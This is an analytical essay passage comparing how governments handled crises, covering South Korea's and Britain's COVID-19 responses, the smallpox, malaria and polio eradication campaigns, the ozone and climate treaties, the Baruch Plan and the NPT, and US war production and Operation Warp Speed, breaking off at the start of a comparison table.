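South Korea's experience helps show what a capable government does in the first weeks of an epidemic, which statistics of this kind cannot. In May 2015 a businessman returned from the Middle East with Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a disease caused by another coronavirus, and visited several hospitals before anyone diagnosed it. One later patient infected about 80 people in a crowded emergency room in Seoul. For more than two weeks the government refused to name the affected hospitals, so people could not avoid them. The outbreak infected 186 people and killed 38.

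Public anger led to changes in the law. Investigators gained the power to trace an infected person's movements through phone and credit card records, and the government had to tell the public where patients had been. Regulators could authorize new tests in an emergency without the usual long review. The government also hired more investigators, built isolation rooms and raised the rank of the disease control agency's head. In December 2019, the agency's experts rehearsed their response to a hypothetical family returning from China with an unknown pneumonia.

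When COVID-19 arrived, South Korea's disease control agency did not have to design a response system. In late January 2020, with only four confirmed cases in the country, officials met representatives of about 20 companies and promised quick approval for a working test. They approved the first one about a week later. The virus then spread through a large church in the city of Daegu, and by the end of February the country was finding more than 900 cases a day. Investigators tested church members and their contacts, and by mid-March the daily count had fallen below 100 without a national stay-at-home order. Fewer than 1,000 people died of COVID-19 in South Korea in 2020, compared with more than 70,000 in Britain, which has about 30 percent more people.

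The MERS outbreak led to lasting reform in South Korea. It helped that the failure was recent and clearly the government's own, and that the remedies were specific. Experience alone does not seem to be enough, since Canada lost 44 people to severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) in 2003 and still had a far higher death rate than South Korea in 2020. Trust between people doesn't obviously explain the difference either, since only about a third of South Koreans told the World Values Survey before the pandemic that most people can be trusted, a smaller share than in Britain. Masks and border checks may also have helped, because South Koreans were already used to wearing masks and a country whose only land border is closed can check nearly everyone who enters. A single case can't show how much each of these factors mattered.

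### Britain's plan for influenza

Britain also had a plan and had held exercises, which helps explain its high score. But the 2011 plan was for influenza. The government assumed that a new pandemic virus would spread whatever it did, so it planned to concentrate on treating the sick, handling the dead and keeping services running until a vaccine was ready. In its 2017 register of national risks, the government said that pandemic influenza could kill up to 750,000 people, but it expected up to 100 deaths from other new infectious diseases.

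In 2016, some British officials held an exercise about an outbreak of MERS in Britain, which led to recommendations to study South Korea's experience and to compare quarantine with self-isolation. But when the pandemic began, Britain still had no system for large-scale testing and tracing. On March 12, 2020, with too few tests even for hospitals, the government stopped testing most people with symptoms and stopped tracing their contacts. South Korea was already testing more than 10,000 people a day.

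The official inquiry, led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, published its first report in July 2024. It concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The 2011 plan was out of date and included too little on how to stop a virus from spreading. Too many bodies shared responsibility, officials had not acted on the lessons of their exercises, and ministers heard too narrow a range of advice and did not question it enough. These failures had more to do with organization and judgment than with a lack of money or scientific talent.

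A second report, in November 2025, examined the decisions themselves and judged that the British governments had done too little, too late. It called February 2020 a lost month. Citing modeling, it said that a lockdown on March 16 instead of March 23 would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July, nearly half of those in the first wave. The number is uncertain, because people had begun to stay at home before the order, and those who avoided infection in the spring could still have caught the virus in the winter. The inquiry also had the benefit of hindsight, whereas in early March nobody could be sure how fast infections were growing, partly because Britain was testing so few people.

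Britain's case suggests one reason the index failed. The index could measure whether a country had published a plan, but not whether the plan would suit the next virus or whether officials would abandon it if it didn't. A plan for the wrong disease can even do harm if it leads ministers to think they are ready.

### Separating capacity from trust and luck

Supporters of the state-capacity explanation can fairly claim that the early findings against it came largely from bad data, and that specific abilities such as mass testing and tracing made a great difference in South Korea. But countries' scores in 2019 were not a good guide to which rich countries would do well. The statistical evidence for trust is more consistent, but it doesn't show that trust caused the better results or explain how it worked before there were vaccines. A country's low death toll in mid-2020 may reflect the virus's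 late arrival there rather than its government's performance.

More studies that compare national totals are unlikely to separate the effects of state capacity from those of trust. If the two have a correlation of 0.8 across countries, estimating their separate effects takes about 2.8 times as many countries as if they were unrelated (1 ÷ (1 − 0.8²)), and there are only about 200 countries. The most informative places would be those where one is high and the other is low, such as districts with efficient officials whom residents distrust, or trusting villages that the state barely reaches. Researchers would need measures of both from before 2020 and direct counts of weekly deaths to see whether capable districts acted sooner or trusting ones complied better once the same rule took effect.

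To measure luck, researchers would also need to know how often the virus entered each place. Geneticists who compared virus samples found that travelers started more than 1,000 separate chains of infection in Britain during the first wave, mostly from Spain, France and Italy. Comparable figures for other countries would show how much of Britain's death toll came from the number of infected arrivals and how much from what the government did after they landed.

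## Why the same states succeeded at one problem and failed at a similar one

Comparing countries that faced the same virus leaves it unclear how much the more successful ones owed to capacity, trust or luck. Another approach is to compare how the same countries handled different problems. The governments that eradicated smallpox in the 1970s had, a few years earlier, given up on eradicating malaria quickly. Countries that stopped making the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer still burn coal and oil. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on international control of atomic energy in 1946, but in 1968 they jointly promoted a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. State capacity is unlikely to explain most of these differences, because the states were largely the same.

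### Smallpox and malaria

In 1955 the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, voted to eradicate malaria. The plan was to spray the inside walls of houses with DDT, an insecticide that keeps killing for months, because the mosquitoes that carry malaria often rest there after feeding. A model by the epidemiologist George Macdonald explains why this looked so promising. A mosquito that picks up the parasite cannot pass it on until the parasite has matured, which takes about ten days, and many mosquitoes die first. If m is the number of mosquitoes per person, p is a mosquito's chance of surviving each day, and n is the number of days the parasite needs, then transmission is proportional to

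m × pⁿ ÷ (−ln p)

Halving the number of mosquitoes halves transmission. If the pathogen takes 10 days to develop inside a mosquito, cutting the mosquitoes' daily survival from 90 to 80 percent reduces transmission by about 85 percent.

Whether that is enough depends on how fast malaria was spreading. If each case would have led to five more, it would now lead to fewer than one, and the disease would die out. But in parts of tropical Africa, where each case would have led to 100 more, it would still lead to about 15. The campaign's results fit this arithmetic. According to *The Global Health System*, the campaign had considerable success in 25 countries, mostly islands and relatively rich countries, but left out much of sub-Saharan Africa from the start. Critics had objected in 1955 that nobody knew what to do there (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011, *Some Lessons for the Future from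 the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)*).

Mosquitoes also adapted. Some in Greece were resistant to DDT by 1951, and in the 1960s researchers confirmed that mosquitoes in southern Mexico were avoiding sprayed walls. The United States had provided more than 85 percent of the money in the WHO's special malaria account, but stopped contributing in 1963. Sri Lanka had been a model for the campaign, but officials there failed to react to four years of worsening figures. Reported cases rose from fewer than 20 in 1963 to hundreds of thousands in 1968 and 1969. In 1969 the World Health Assembly conceded that some countries would have to settle for controlling malaria rather than eradicating it.

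Smallpox was an easier target. It had no animal host, and people without symptoms did not spread it, according to *Lessons and Benefits*, the last chapter of the campaign's official history (Fenner, Henderson and colleagues, 1988). The freeze-dried vaccine also kept for more than a month at 37°C, so teams could travel without refrigerators (Henderson and Klepac, *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*, 2013). Polio, which is also in the table, has some of the same advantages. The costs in the table are not adjusted for inflation.

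| | Smallpox | Malaria | Polio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main global campaign | 1967–77 | 1955–69 | 1988 to present |
| Visible infections | Nearly all that spread | Many carriers feel well | About 1 in 200 causes paralysis |
| Where it survives | People | People and mosquitoes | People |
| Main tool | One dose of heat-stable vaccine | DDT once or twice a year | Several doses of refrigerated vaccine |
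| Cost | About $300 million | Over $2.5 billion (1957–75) | Over $20 billion |

Because the smallpox rash was easy to recognize, health workers did not have to vaccinate everyone. They searched for patients, isolated them and vaccinated the people around them, so that the virus ran out of people to infect. This method, ring vaccination, also tolerated mistakes, whereas the malaria planners had demanded total coverage and perfect execution. *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, the official history, says vaccinators usually came during the day, when some residents were away, but even this incomplete vaccination usually contained outbreaks eventually in Africa and South America.

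A weak state could therefore succeed against smallpox. The smallpox campaign began in January 1967 in 21 countries in western and central Africa, including some of the world's poorest, and 17 of the 21 were free of the disease within two years. *Global Fight against Malaria* attributes the malaria campaign's difficulties in the poorest countries partly to a shortage of trained sprayers and reliable transport. Western Africa also had poor transport and few health services, but the smallpox campaign depended less on either.

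India needed far more organization to eliminate smallpox. Case reports often arrived too late because they passed through so many offices, so 130,000 health workers searched villages, and eventually every house, in ten-day sweeps. India had its last case little more than 18 months after the first sweep. The world's last natural case followed in Somalia in October 1977.

The nature of smallpox cannot explain when it was eradicated, though, because the disease had no animal host in 1800 either, and Edward Jenner had already shown that vaccination worked. Researchers and managers later made eradication easier. Perhaps 80 percent of the vaccine intended for the campaign in 1967 was seriously substandard, but by 1973 all of it met the standards. A new forked needle used a quarter of the usual dose, and a vaccinator could learn to use it in 15 minutes.

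Politics helped too. The Soviet Union proposed the campaign in 1958 and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. American support began almost by accident. Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso) hosted a trial of a measles vaccine, and its neighbors asked for the vaccine too. Henderson, who then worked for the US Centers for Disease Control, thought these countries could never afford to continue measles vaccination once American aid ended. He proposed adding smallpox vaccine, which cost only a cent or two a dose, and President Johnson approved a plan for 18 countries. The following year the Assembly approved funding for the global campaign with 60 votes, two more than it needed.

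Neither superpower had to give up anything important to support smallpox eradication. In 1968 the United States spent about $150 million protecting itself from smallpox, which it no longer had, while the whole eradication campaign cost an average of $23 million a year. Even so, Fenner and colleagues think that success was uncertain until the final months and that political luck decided the outcome in several countries. Some of them ran the campaign and had reason to stress its difficulty, but their claim about luck is more credible because people rarely exaggerate the role of luck in their own success.

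The malaria campaign's design made its task harder. Its leaders considered further research unnecessary, dropped older measures such as draining marshes, and discouraged local experts from changing the plan. A more flexible campaign might have prevented Sri Lanka's epidemic, but it probably would not have eradicated malaria, because nobody has managed that since, even with better drugs and nets and a vaccine. TRT World's *New tools against malaria save 1M lives but threats persist, WHO says* reports an estimated 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024. But 47 countries are now certified free of malaria, and The ICIR's *Nigeria leads as global malaria deaths rise to 610,000* (2026) reports that the number of countries where it is endemic fell from 108 to 80 between 2000 and 2024.

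### Polio's last cases

In 1988, when polio was paralyzing an estimated 350,000 people a year, the World Health Assembly voted to eradicate it by 2000. The campaign has since cut wild polio cases by more than 99.9 percent, but it has not eradicated the disease.

Polio is hard to eradicate mainly because most infections cause no obvious symptoms. If one infection in 200 causes paralysis, the chance that 100 infections cause none is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61 percent. The virus can therefore spread through a whole village unnoticed, so health workers cannot use ring vaccination as they did against smallpox. They have to vaccinate nearly every child repeatedly. In a single week-long round, Pakistan sends more than 400,000 workers door to door to reach 45 million children, according to Arab News' *Pakistan to launch last nationwide polio vaccination campaign of this year* (2026). The weakened virus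 in the oral vaccine can also spread among unvaccinated people and regain its ability to paralyze.

Polio is a weakest-link problem, and wild polio is now endemic only in Pakistan and Afghanistan. VOA's *WHO reports six more polio cases in Afghanistan* (2026) gives worldwide totals of 52 cases in 2025 and 48 in 2026 through late October. IANS's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case in 2026 from Khyber Pakhtunkhwa* (2026) puts Pakistan's count at 11 by December 1. Adding Afghanistan's 42 cases brings the 2026 total to at least 53.

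Afghanistan had only 21 cases in 2025. VOA links the increase to a Taliban ban on house-to-house vaccination in September 2024, although 18 Afghan children had already fallen ill that year before the ban. Afghan officials blame the return of refugees from Pakistan, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). These explanations could both be right, since an infected child who returns is more likely to spread polio to unvaccinated neighbors. In Pakistan, cases have fallen even though gunmen have kidnapped polio workers and killed police guarding them. The WHO aims to certify the end of wild polio in 2027, but The National's *Polio funding cuts and war threaten 40-year effort to wipe out disease* (2025) reports that the program faced a 30 percent funding cut for 2026.

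Polio is good evidence for the structural view because experts described the problem in advance. In 1988 Fenner and colleagues warned about polio's hidden infections and the vaccine's need for repeated doses and refrigeration. They also thought that guinea worm, a parasite people swallow in drinking water, had several features that favored eradication, and that a campaign against measles would be premature. Guinea worm has since fallen from about 3.5 million cases a year to 15 in 2024, while nearly 10 million people caught measles in 2025. Their doubts about yaws were less accurate if they meant that nobody would try again, because the WHO later set a new target for eradicating it. Still, the features of each disease predicted more than a ranking of governments could have.

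### The ozone layer and the climate

Manufacturers once used gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halving CFC use by 1999. They later agreed to end almost all use by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones. Every country has now joined the protocol.

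Climate agreements have achieved less. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required rich countries to cut greenhouse gas emissions to about 5 percent below their 1990 level by 2008–12, but the United States never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries choose their own targets and face no penalty for missing them.

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2007) explains the American decisions largely by each treaty's expected costs and benefits for the United States. The table shows the estimates he discusses, in billions of dollars. The ozone figures come from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the climate figures from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

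| | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 |
| The same cuts by the United States alone | 1,373 | 21 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 12 | 325 |

By these estimates, the United States would have gained about $65 for every dollar it spent protecting the ozone layer, even if no other country had acted. It therefore had reason to act alone, although countries might be expected to leave an additive problem like this one to others. Carrying out Kyoto alone would have returned less than 4 cents on the dollar.

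These figures depend heavily on their assumptions. Most of the ozone benefit came from putting a value on skin cancer deaths prevented over more than a century. The Kyoto estimate covered a treaty that set no targets for China or India, and more recent estimates of the damage from carbon dioxide are much higher. The environmental lawyer Magraw (2008) objected that Sunstein underestimated how many more human activities cause climate change than ozone depletion. A few dozen companies made nearly all CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter, while fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy.

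*Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Orszag and Dinan, 2008) notes that the United States was an early supporter of ozone controls but opposed binding limits on greenhouse gases, while Britain was reluctant about ozone controls but supported action on climate. Neither country was simply greener or better governed, and national costs and benefits help to explain the difference. Britain exported a lot of CFCs, and its greenhouse gas emissions were already falling as power stations switched from coal to gas. American companies had less to lose from CFC controls, partly because consumers had turned away from spray cans in the 1970s and pushed manufacturers to look for alternatives.

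The Montreal negotiators also gave other countries incentives to join. Members agreed to stop importing CFCs from nonmembers, and later restricted trade in products that contained them. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992. China and India wanted money before they would join, so in 1990 members created a fund to help poorer countries switch to substitutes. It has since spent around $5 billion, which rich countries could easily afford. By comparison, they provided or raised $116 billion in climate finance for poorer countries in 2022 alone, and the recipients said they needed far more.

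Countries could also detect cheating from a distance. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal production, and emissions fell again.

The ozone layer is slowly recovering. NASA and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration ranked the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fifth smallest since 1992, and scientists expect ozone there to return to its 1980 level around 2066. But carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached a record of about 38 billion tons in 2025, roughly two-thirds more than in 1990. Climate policy has still reduced expected warming. The United Nations Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, down from nearly 3.5°C when countries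 adopted the Paris Agreement. The United States left that agreement for the second time in January 2026.

An amendment to the Montreal Protocol allows a closer comparison. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 countries agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to phase down HFCs. The US Senate had voted 95–0 in 1997 against any climate treaty like Kyoto, but it approved the Kigali amendment by 69 votes to 27 in 2022. American companies already made substitutes for HFCs and expected to sell more of them. Both votes concerned the same danger, so the difference in costs and the Montreal Protocol's existing institutions probably mattered more than senators' general views on global warming.

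Costs can change, as they did for CFC substitutes once companies knew that a ban was coming. Solar power became about 90 percent cheaper between 2010 and 2023, partly because of German subsidies and Chinese factories. In January 2026 the European Union began to charge for the carbon emitted in making certain imports, such as steel and cement. This gives exporting countries a reason to tax carbon themselves, much as the Montreal Protocol's trade rules gave countries a reason to join it. Replacing an energy system still takes far longer than replacing the gas in spray cans.

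### The Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for atomic energy to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, starting with uranium mines, and inspect the rest. No country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, once the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries ban nuclear weapons and destroy those they had before working out controls. In December a UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

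Neither sequence was safe for both sides. Baruch's would have let the Americans keep their monopoly by never declaring the controls good enough. Gromyko's would have required them to trust a secretive government that was already trying to build a bomb. The United States had only about nine bombs in 1946, so a country that hid a few could have dominated a disarmed world. Inspectors would have had to catch nearly every violation in the Soviet Union, which admitted few foreigners. A more conciliatory negotiator than Baruch might have given the Soviet Union less to object to, but Stalin would probably have refused anyway because he had made the bomb a priority.

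The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970, asked much less of the superpowers. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their weapons, and promised only to negotiate toward disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire any and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return they gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Most of them had no weapons program to give up, and both superpowers wanted to keep the bomb away from West Germany in particular. (People who propose treaties on AI often cite both the Baruch Plan and the NPT.)

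The verification task was also easier. Inspectors compare a country's records with the nuclear material at its declared sites, and try to detect the loss of about 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb. A missed bomb would be dangerous but would not leave the superpowers defenseless, because each still had thousands of its own. The method failed in Iraq, which ran a secret weapons program until 1991, so in 1997 the IAEA introduced a stronger agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. The IAEA's inspections cost around €160 million a year. The nuclear-armed states spent about $100 billion on their weapons in 2024, according to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons.

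In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do: the five that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs but dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991. The difference between Kennedy's number and today's does not measure what the NPT achieved, because Kennedy was arguing for a nuclear test ban and had reason to stress the danger.

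Many scholars give the credit to deterrence and alliances instead. A country under American protection has less need of its own bomb and may lose that protection if it builds one. Gene Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) argues that American threats to withdraw troops helped stop West Germany from seeking nuclear weapons. The United States put similar pressure on South Korea in the 1970s. On this view, the treaty changed little because the countries that signed it had already decided against the bomb.

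Alliances must be part of the explanation, but they don't account for every case. Britain and France built bombs although they belonged to the same alliance as West Germany, and Sweden gave up its program without a formal ally. *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu 2016) tries to adjust for the fact that countries without nuclear ambitions are more likely to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and still finds that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. But no statistical adjustment can fully capture a government's secret intentions. The treaty and the alliances also reinforced each other, since American officials could demand that an ally sign, and inspectors could then check whether it complied.

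Both have weakened recently. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026. If more countries now seek the bomb while the NPT remains in force, that will support the view that security guarantees were the main reason more countries had not sought it earlier.

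### How much structure explains

The structure of the problem explains more of the contrast between smallpox and malaria than of the other two contrasts, because many of the same health services worked on both diseases and the biological differences were large. It also explains much of the contrast between ozone and climate. It explains less about nuclear weapons, because the Soviet Union was far stronger in 1968 than in 1946. The NPT was also designed with a more modest aim than the Baruch Plan, which made the problem easier and accounts for some of the treaty's success.

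A problem's structure affects how much effort success requires, but people can change that structure. Vaccine makers removed the need for refrigerators. Negotiators in Montreal used trade rules to make it costly to stay outside the treaty, and the NPT dropped the demand that the superpowers disarm first. These changes worked partly because the underlying problems allowed them; no trade rule would have helped against mosquitoes that avoided sprayed walls.

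Luck can also affect a problem's structure before anyone tries to solve it. The chemist Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on ozone, pointed out that industry might have based its products on bromine instead of chlorine. Bromine destroys ozone far more effectively, so the ozone hole would probably have been worldwide and year-round by the 1970s, before scientists understood the cause. The same governments would have faced a much worse emergency with less warning.

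Three pairs are too few to settle how much structure matters, especially since they were chosen for their outcomes. The smallpox campaign's managers had also learned from the malaria campaign, so the two results are not independent. In a fairer test, researchers would give structural scores to a full list of international campaigns without knowing how each one ended, then check whether those scores predict success better than the capacity of the states involved does.

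Veterinarians eradicated rinderpest, a cattle disease caused by a close relative of the measles virus, by 2011, including in some of the world's weakest states. Measles also has a cheap vaccine, and it has no animal host, but one case can infect around 15 people if nobody is immune. Stopping it requires at least 93 percent of people (1 − 1/15) to be immune, compared with about 80 percent for a disease that infects five. According to Africanews' *Measles deaths hit historic low, WHO warns of vaccine gaps* (2026), only 77 percent of children worldwide received a second dose in 2025, and even in high-income countries the figure was 91 percent. Comparing the two diseases could show whether measles survives because it spreads so easily or because some parents see less reason to vaccinate their children than farmers had to protect their cattle.

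Comparing chemical and biological weapons would test how much verification matters. Many of the same countries joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which has no inspectors, and the 1993 convention against chemical weapons, which does. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological program after signing the 1972 convention. Inspectors confirmed in 2023 that members of the chemical convention had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, although Syria had used chemical weapons after joining. Researchers would still need to separate the effect of inspections from the effect of the Cold War ending, for example by comparing how the same governments treated both kinds of weapon in the same years.

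## How fast can a state build the capacity it lacks?

The smallpox campaign had ten years to improve its vaccine and train its staff. Most crises allow much less time, so it matters whether a government can build the capacity it needs after one has begun. The Chinese famine of the 1870s suggests that it can't, because a government can't fill its granaries during a drought. Optimists cite two American successes. The United States had almost no arms industry in 1939 but was making more arms than any other country four years later, and in 2020 it was manufacturing COVID-19 vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. Both are examples of surge capacity, the ability to expand output, staff or authority quickly during a crisis.

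### American war production

Gropman (1996) judges in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* that no major power was less prepared for war in 1939 than the United States. The US Army had fewer than 200,000 men, and soldiers on maneuvers carried broomsticks instead of rifles. The table shows how far US mobilization had advanced by its peak years.

| | Before | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| War's share of national output | under 2% (1939) | 40% (1944) |
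| Aircraft built | 5,865 (1939) | 96,379 (1944) |
| Tanks built | 309 (1940) | 29,500 (1943) |
| Aircraft factory floor space (million square feet) | 13 (prewar) | 167 (1943) |
| Unemployed people | 8.1 million (1940) | 0.7 million (1944) |

*The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces, puts the cost of the aircraft program at almost $45 billion, about a quarter of all American spending on munitions. Factories that had built planes largely by hand in 1940 were mass-producing them by 1944.

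The American surge in munitions production took about three and a half years, longer than people tend to remember. President Roosevelt called for the capacity to build 50,000 planes a year in May 1940, as Germany invaded France, and munitions output peaked in late 1943 and early 1944. Counting from the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 shortens this to two years, but leaves out important preparations. Britain and France had been placing orders since 1939. Spending on factory construction was about $2 billion in 1940, more than $4 billion in 1941 and almost $8.5 billion in 1942, so roughly two-fifths of the three-year total came before the United States was fully at war.

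The Depression had also left millions of people without work, so the country could expand arms production while taking fewer workers from other jobs. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, found that munitions output grew faster in months that followed higher unemployment. This is consistent with idle workers making the surge easier, but unemployment and the growth rate both fell as the war went on, so part of the relationship may be coincidence.

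Companies were slower to convert. According to the historian Tassava, executives in many industries resisted switching to military production in 1940–42 because competitors that kept making civilian goods could take their customers. The government solved this collective-action problem for carmakers in early 1942 by stopping all civilian car production, so that no company could lose buyers to a rival.

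Gropman rejects the word "miracle". American industrial production grew by 45 percent from 1941 to 1944, compared with 38 percent in the peacetime boom of 1921–24, and no enemy bombed its factories. The United States also never mobilized as fully as its allies. In 1943, 35 percent of its working population was in the armed forces or war industry, compared with 38 percent in Germany, 45 percent in Britain and 54 percent in the Soviet Union. (These figures support Mann's claim that Britain mobilized more fully than Nazi Germany, but contradict his claim that it also outdid the Soviet Union.)

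### Priorities and the Controlled Materials Plan

Officials at first rationed scarce materials by giving each contract a priority rating, and manufacturers had to fill higher-rated orders first. But no official wanted the blame for delaying a weapon, so nearly every contract got the top rating, A-1. Contractors, who could pass ratings on to their suppliers, also gave nearly every order an A-1. In November 1941 the government divided A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and it later added even higher ratings.

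The rating system failed because it set the order in which buyers were served without limiting how much they could order. If mills can make 100 tons of steel and officials issue top ratings for 150, they can't use the ratings to decide who goes without. The Controlled Materials Plan, which the War Production Board announced in November 1942, rationed quantities instead. It covered carbon steel, alloy steel, copper and aluminum in the forms listed in the Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942). Almost every weapon needed at least one of these metals, so limiting them would also limit demand for everything else.

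Under the plan, each "claimant agency", such as the Navy, estimated how much metal it needed. The board compared these requests with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment, and the agency had to cut its programs to fit. The agency then divided its allotment among its main contractors, who passed numbered shares down to their suppliers. Mills at the end of the chain accepted the numbers like ration tickets. The plan began with seven claimant agencies and had 14 when U.S. Naval Institute (1943) described it that August.

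Landon-Lane and Rockoff's analysis of monthly figures casts doubt on how much the plan contributed to the success of the whole mobilization. Many historians have credited it with that success, partly because munitions output nearly doubled between 1942 and 1943. But the plan began only on a trial basis in April 1943, and output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime maximum when the plan became compulsory in July. In their statistical tests, growth in most kinds of munitions sped up in January 1942 and slowed in late 1943 or in 1944. Only ammunition growth sped up in between, in February 1943, before the plan took effect. Metal was no longer very scarce either. In the last quarter of 1943, contractors received allotments for only 88 percent of the available aluminum.

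Landon-Lane and Rockoff doubt that the plan prevented a collapse, because a factory that has trained its workers and found its suppliers can usually maintain its output. They think the delay before 1943 was mostly the time it took to build plants. They compare the mobilization to the California gold rush, in which high profits attracted people without a central plan.

These arguments are convincing about this plan but less so about government direction in general. The acceleration of January 1942 coincided with the creation of the War Production Board, and civilian car production ended within weeks. The government also paid for 97 percent of construction in the synthetic rubber industry, whereas prospectors in California had to pay for their own mines.

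### Operation Warp Speed

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between its health and defense departments, on May 15, 2020. The goal was 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. The program chose six vaccines that used three technologies, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. Moderna and Pfizer used messenger RNA, which instructs the body's cells to make a protein from the virus. Janssen and AstraZeneca used a harmless virus to deliver similar instructions, while Novavax and Sanofi used the protein itself.

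Investing in several technologies protected the program against a flaw that all vaccines of one type might share. Suppose each technology has a 50 percent chance of working, and each vaccine has a 60 percent chance of success if its technology works. Six vaccines of one type would give about a 50 percent chance of at least one success (0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁶)). Two vaccines of each of three types would raise that to about 80 percent (1 − 0.58³, because each pair has a 42 percent chance of producing at least one success).

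The government also changed the order of work. A company normally waits for trial results before it pays for large-scale production, because it could lose the whole investment if the vaccine fails. Under Warp Speed, companies made doses while the trials were still running, and the government bore much of the risk. Pfizer paid for its own research, but the government promised to buy its doses if regulators authorized them. Companies still had to complete large trials before authorization. The first vaccinations outside trials took place on December 14, seven months after the announcement. The first two vaccines were each about 95 percent effective in trials.

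The program met its target date but produced fewer doses than planned. Companies had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January 2021. Some supplies that had previously shipped within a week took four to 12 weeks to arrive. By September, the government had acquired more than 673 million doses and committed at least $29.8 billion, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2022). That sum is little more than 1 percent of the $2.2 trillion cost of the March 2020 relief act.

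Warp Speed probably did more to supply large quantities of vaccine early than to make the vaccines possible. Much of the scientific work was decades old. Researchers had experimented with messenger RNA since around 1990, and in 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to alter it so that it caused less inflammation. Scientists working on MERS later learned to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape that makes the best target for a vaccine. This earlier work allowed Moderna to begin its first human trial on March 16, 2020, nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome and two months before Warp Speed existed. Britain began vaccinating people with Pfizer's vaccine six days before the United States did.

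### Testing and vaccination

The same government had failed at an easier scientific task a few months earlier. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed a test within weeks of the genome's publication on January 12 and began sending it to state laboratories on February 5, according to SciTechDaily. The kits sometimes detected the virus in samples that contained none. A final quality check on February 6 suggested that the kit could fail 33 percent of the time, according to NPR's *CDC Report* (2020), but the CDC sent it out anyway.

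Haste seems to have contributed to the fault. The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) interviewed the people involved, and its report, as quoted by the laboratory news site Dark Daily, describes a CDC laboratory under pressure to work quickly. That laboratory insisted that another laboratory supply both viral material and test ingredients, although staff usually kept the two kinds of work apart to avoid contamination. The inspector general could not rule out contamination, and the CDC's own scientists later blamed both contamination and poor design.

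A faulty kit would have mattered less if others had been available. But until the end of February, American laboratories that had designed their own tests needed federal authorization before using them on patients, and few had it. South Korea had turned to private companies in January. POGO's *CDC Whistleblower Identified the Fatal Flaw in Testing Years Ago* reports that the CDC scientist Robert Lanciotti had warned after the Zika epidemic against relying on the CDC alone for early testing.

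On February 26, regulators let laboratories use the CDC's test kit without its most troublesome component, and by March 3, 46 public laboratories could run it. The fix came three weeks after the CDC shipped the first kits, long enough for an unchecked epidemic to grow many times over. By December, American laboratories were running well over a million tests a day, so the country had the means to test widely but did not use them soon enough.

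Delivering the vaccines also went badly at first. Warp Speed's job included distribution from the beginning, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021). Officials hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December 2020 but reached fewer than 3 million. States had to organize most of the work. They had asked for about $8 billion in the fall, but Congress did not approve a similar amount until late December. The federal government changed its initial approach between November and mid-February. GAO later listed the changes, along with complaints from people who had to carry out the approach.

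The pace then rose above 3 million doses a day in April 2021, but it stopped rising when willing recipients became harder to find. Money and practice could fix a shortage of appointments more easily than a lack of trust.

### The conditions for a surge

War production and vaccine development had five things in common: a measurable goal, an existing industry, funding without the normal limits, delegated authority, and tolerance of waste. The table compares both efforts with the two weaker ones.

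| Condition | War production | Vaccine development | Early testing | Early vaccination |
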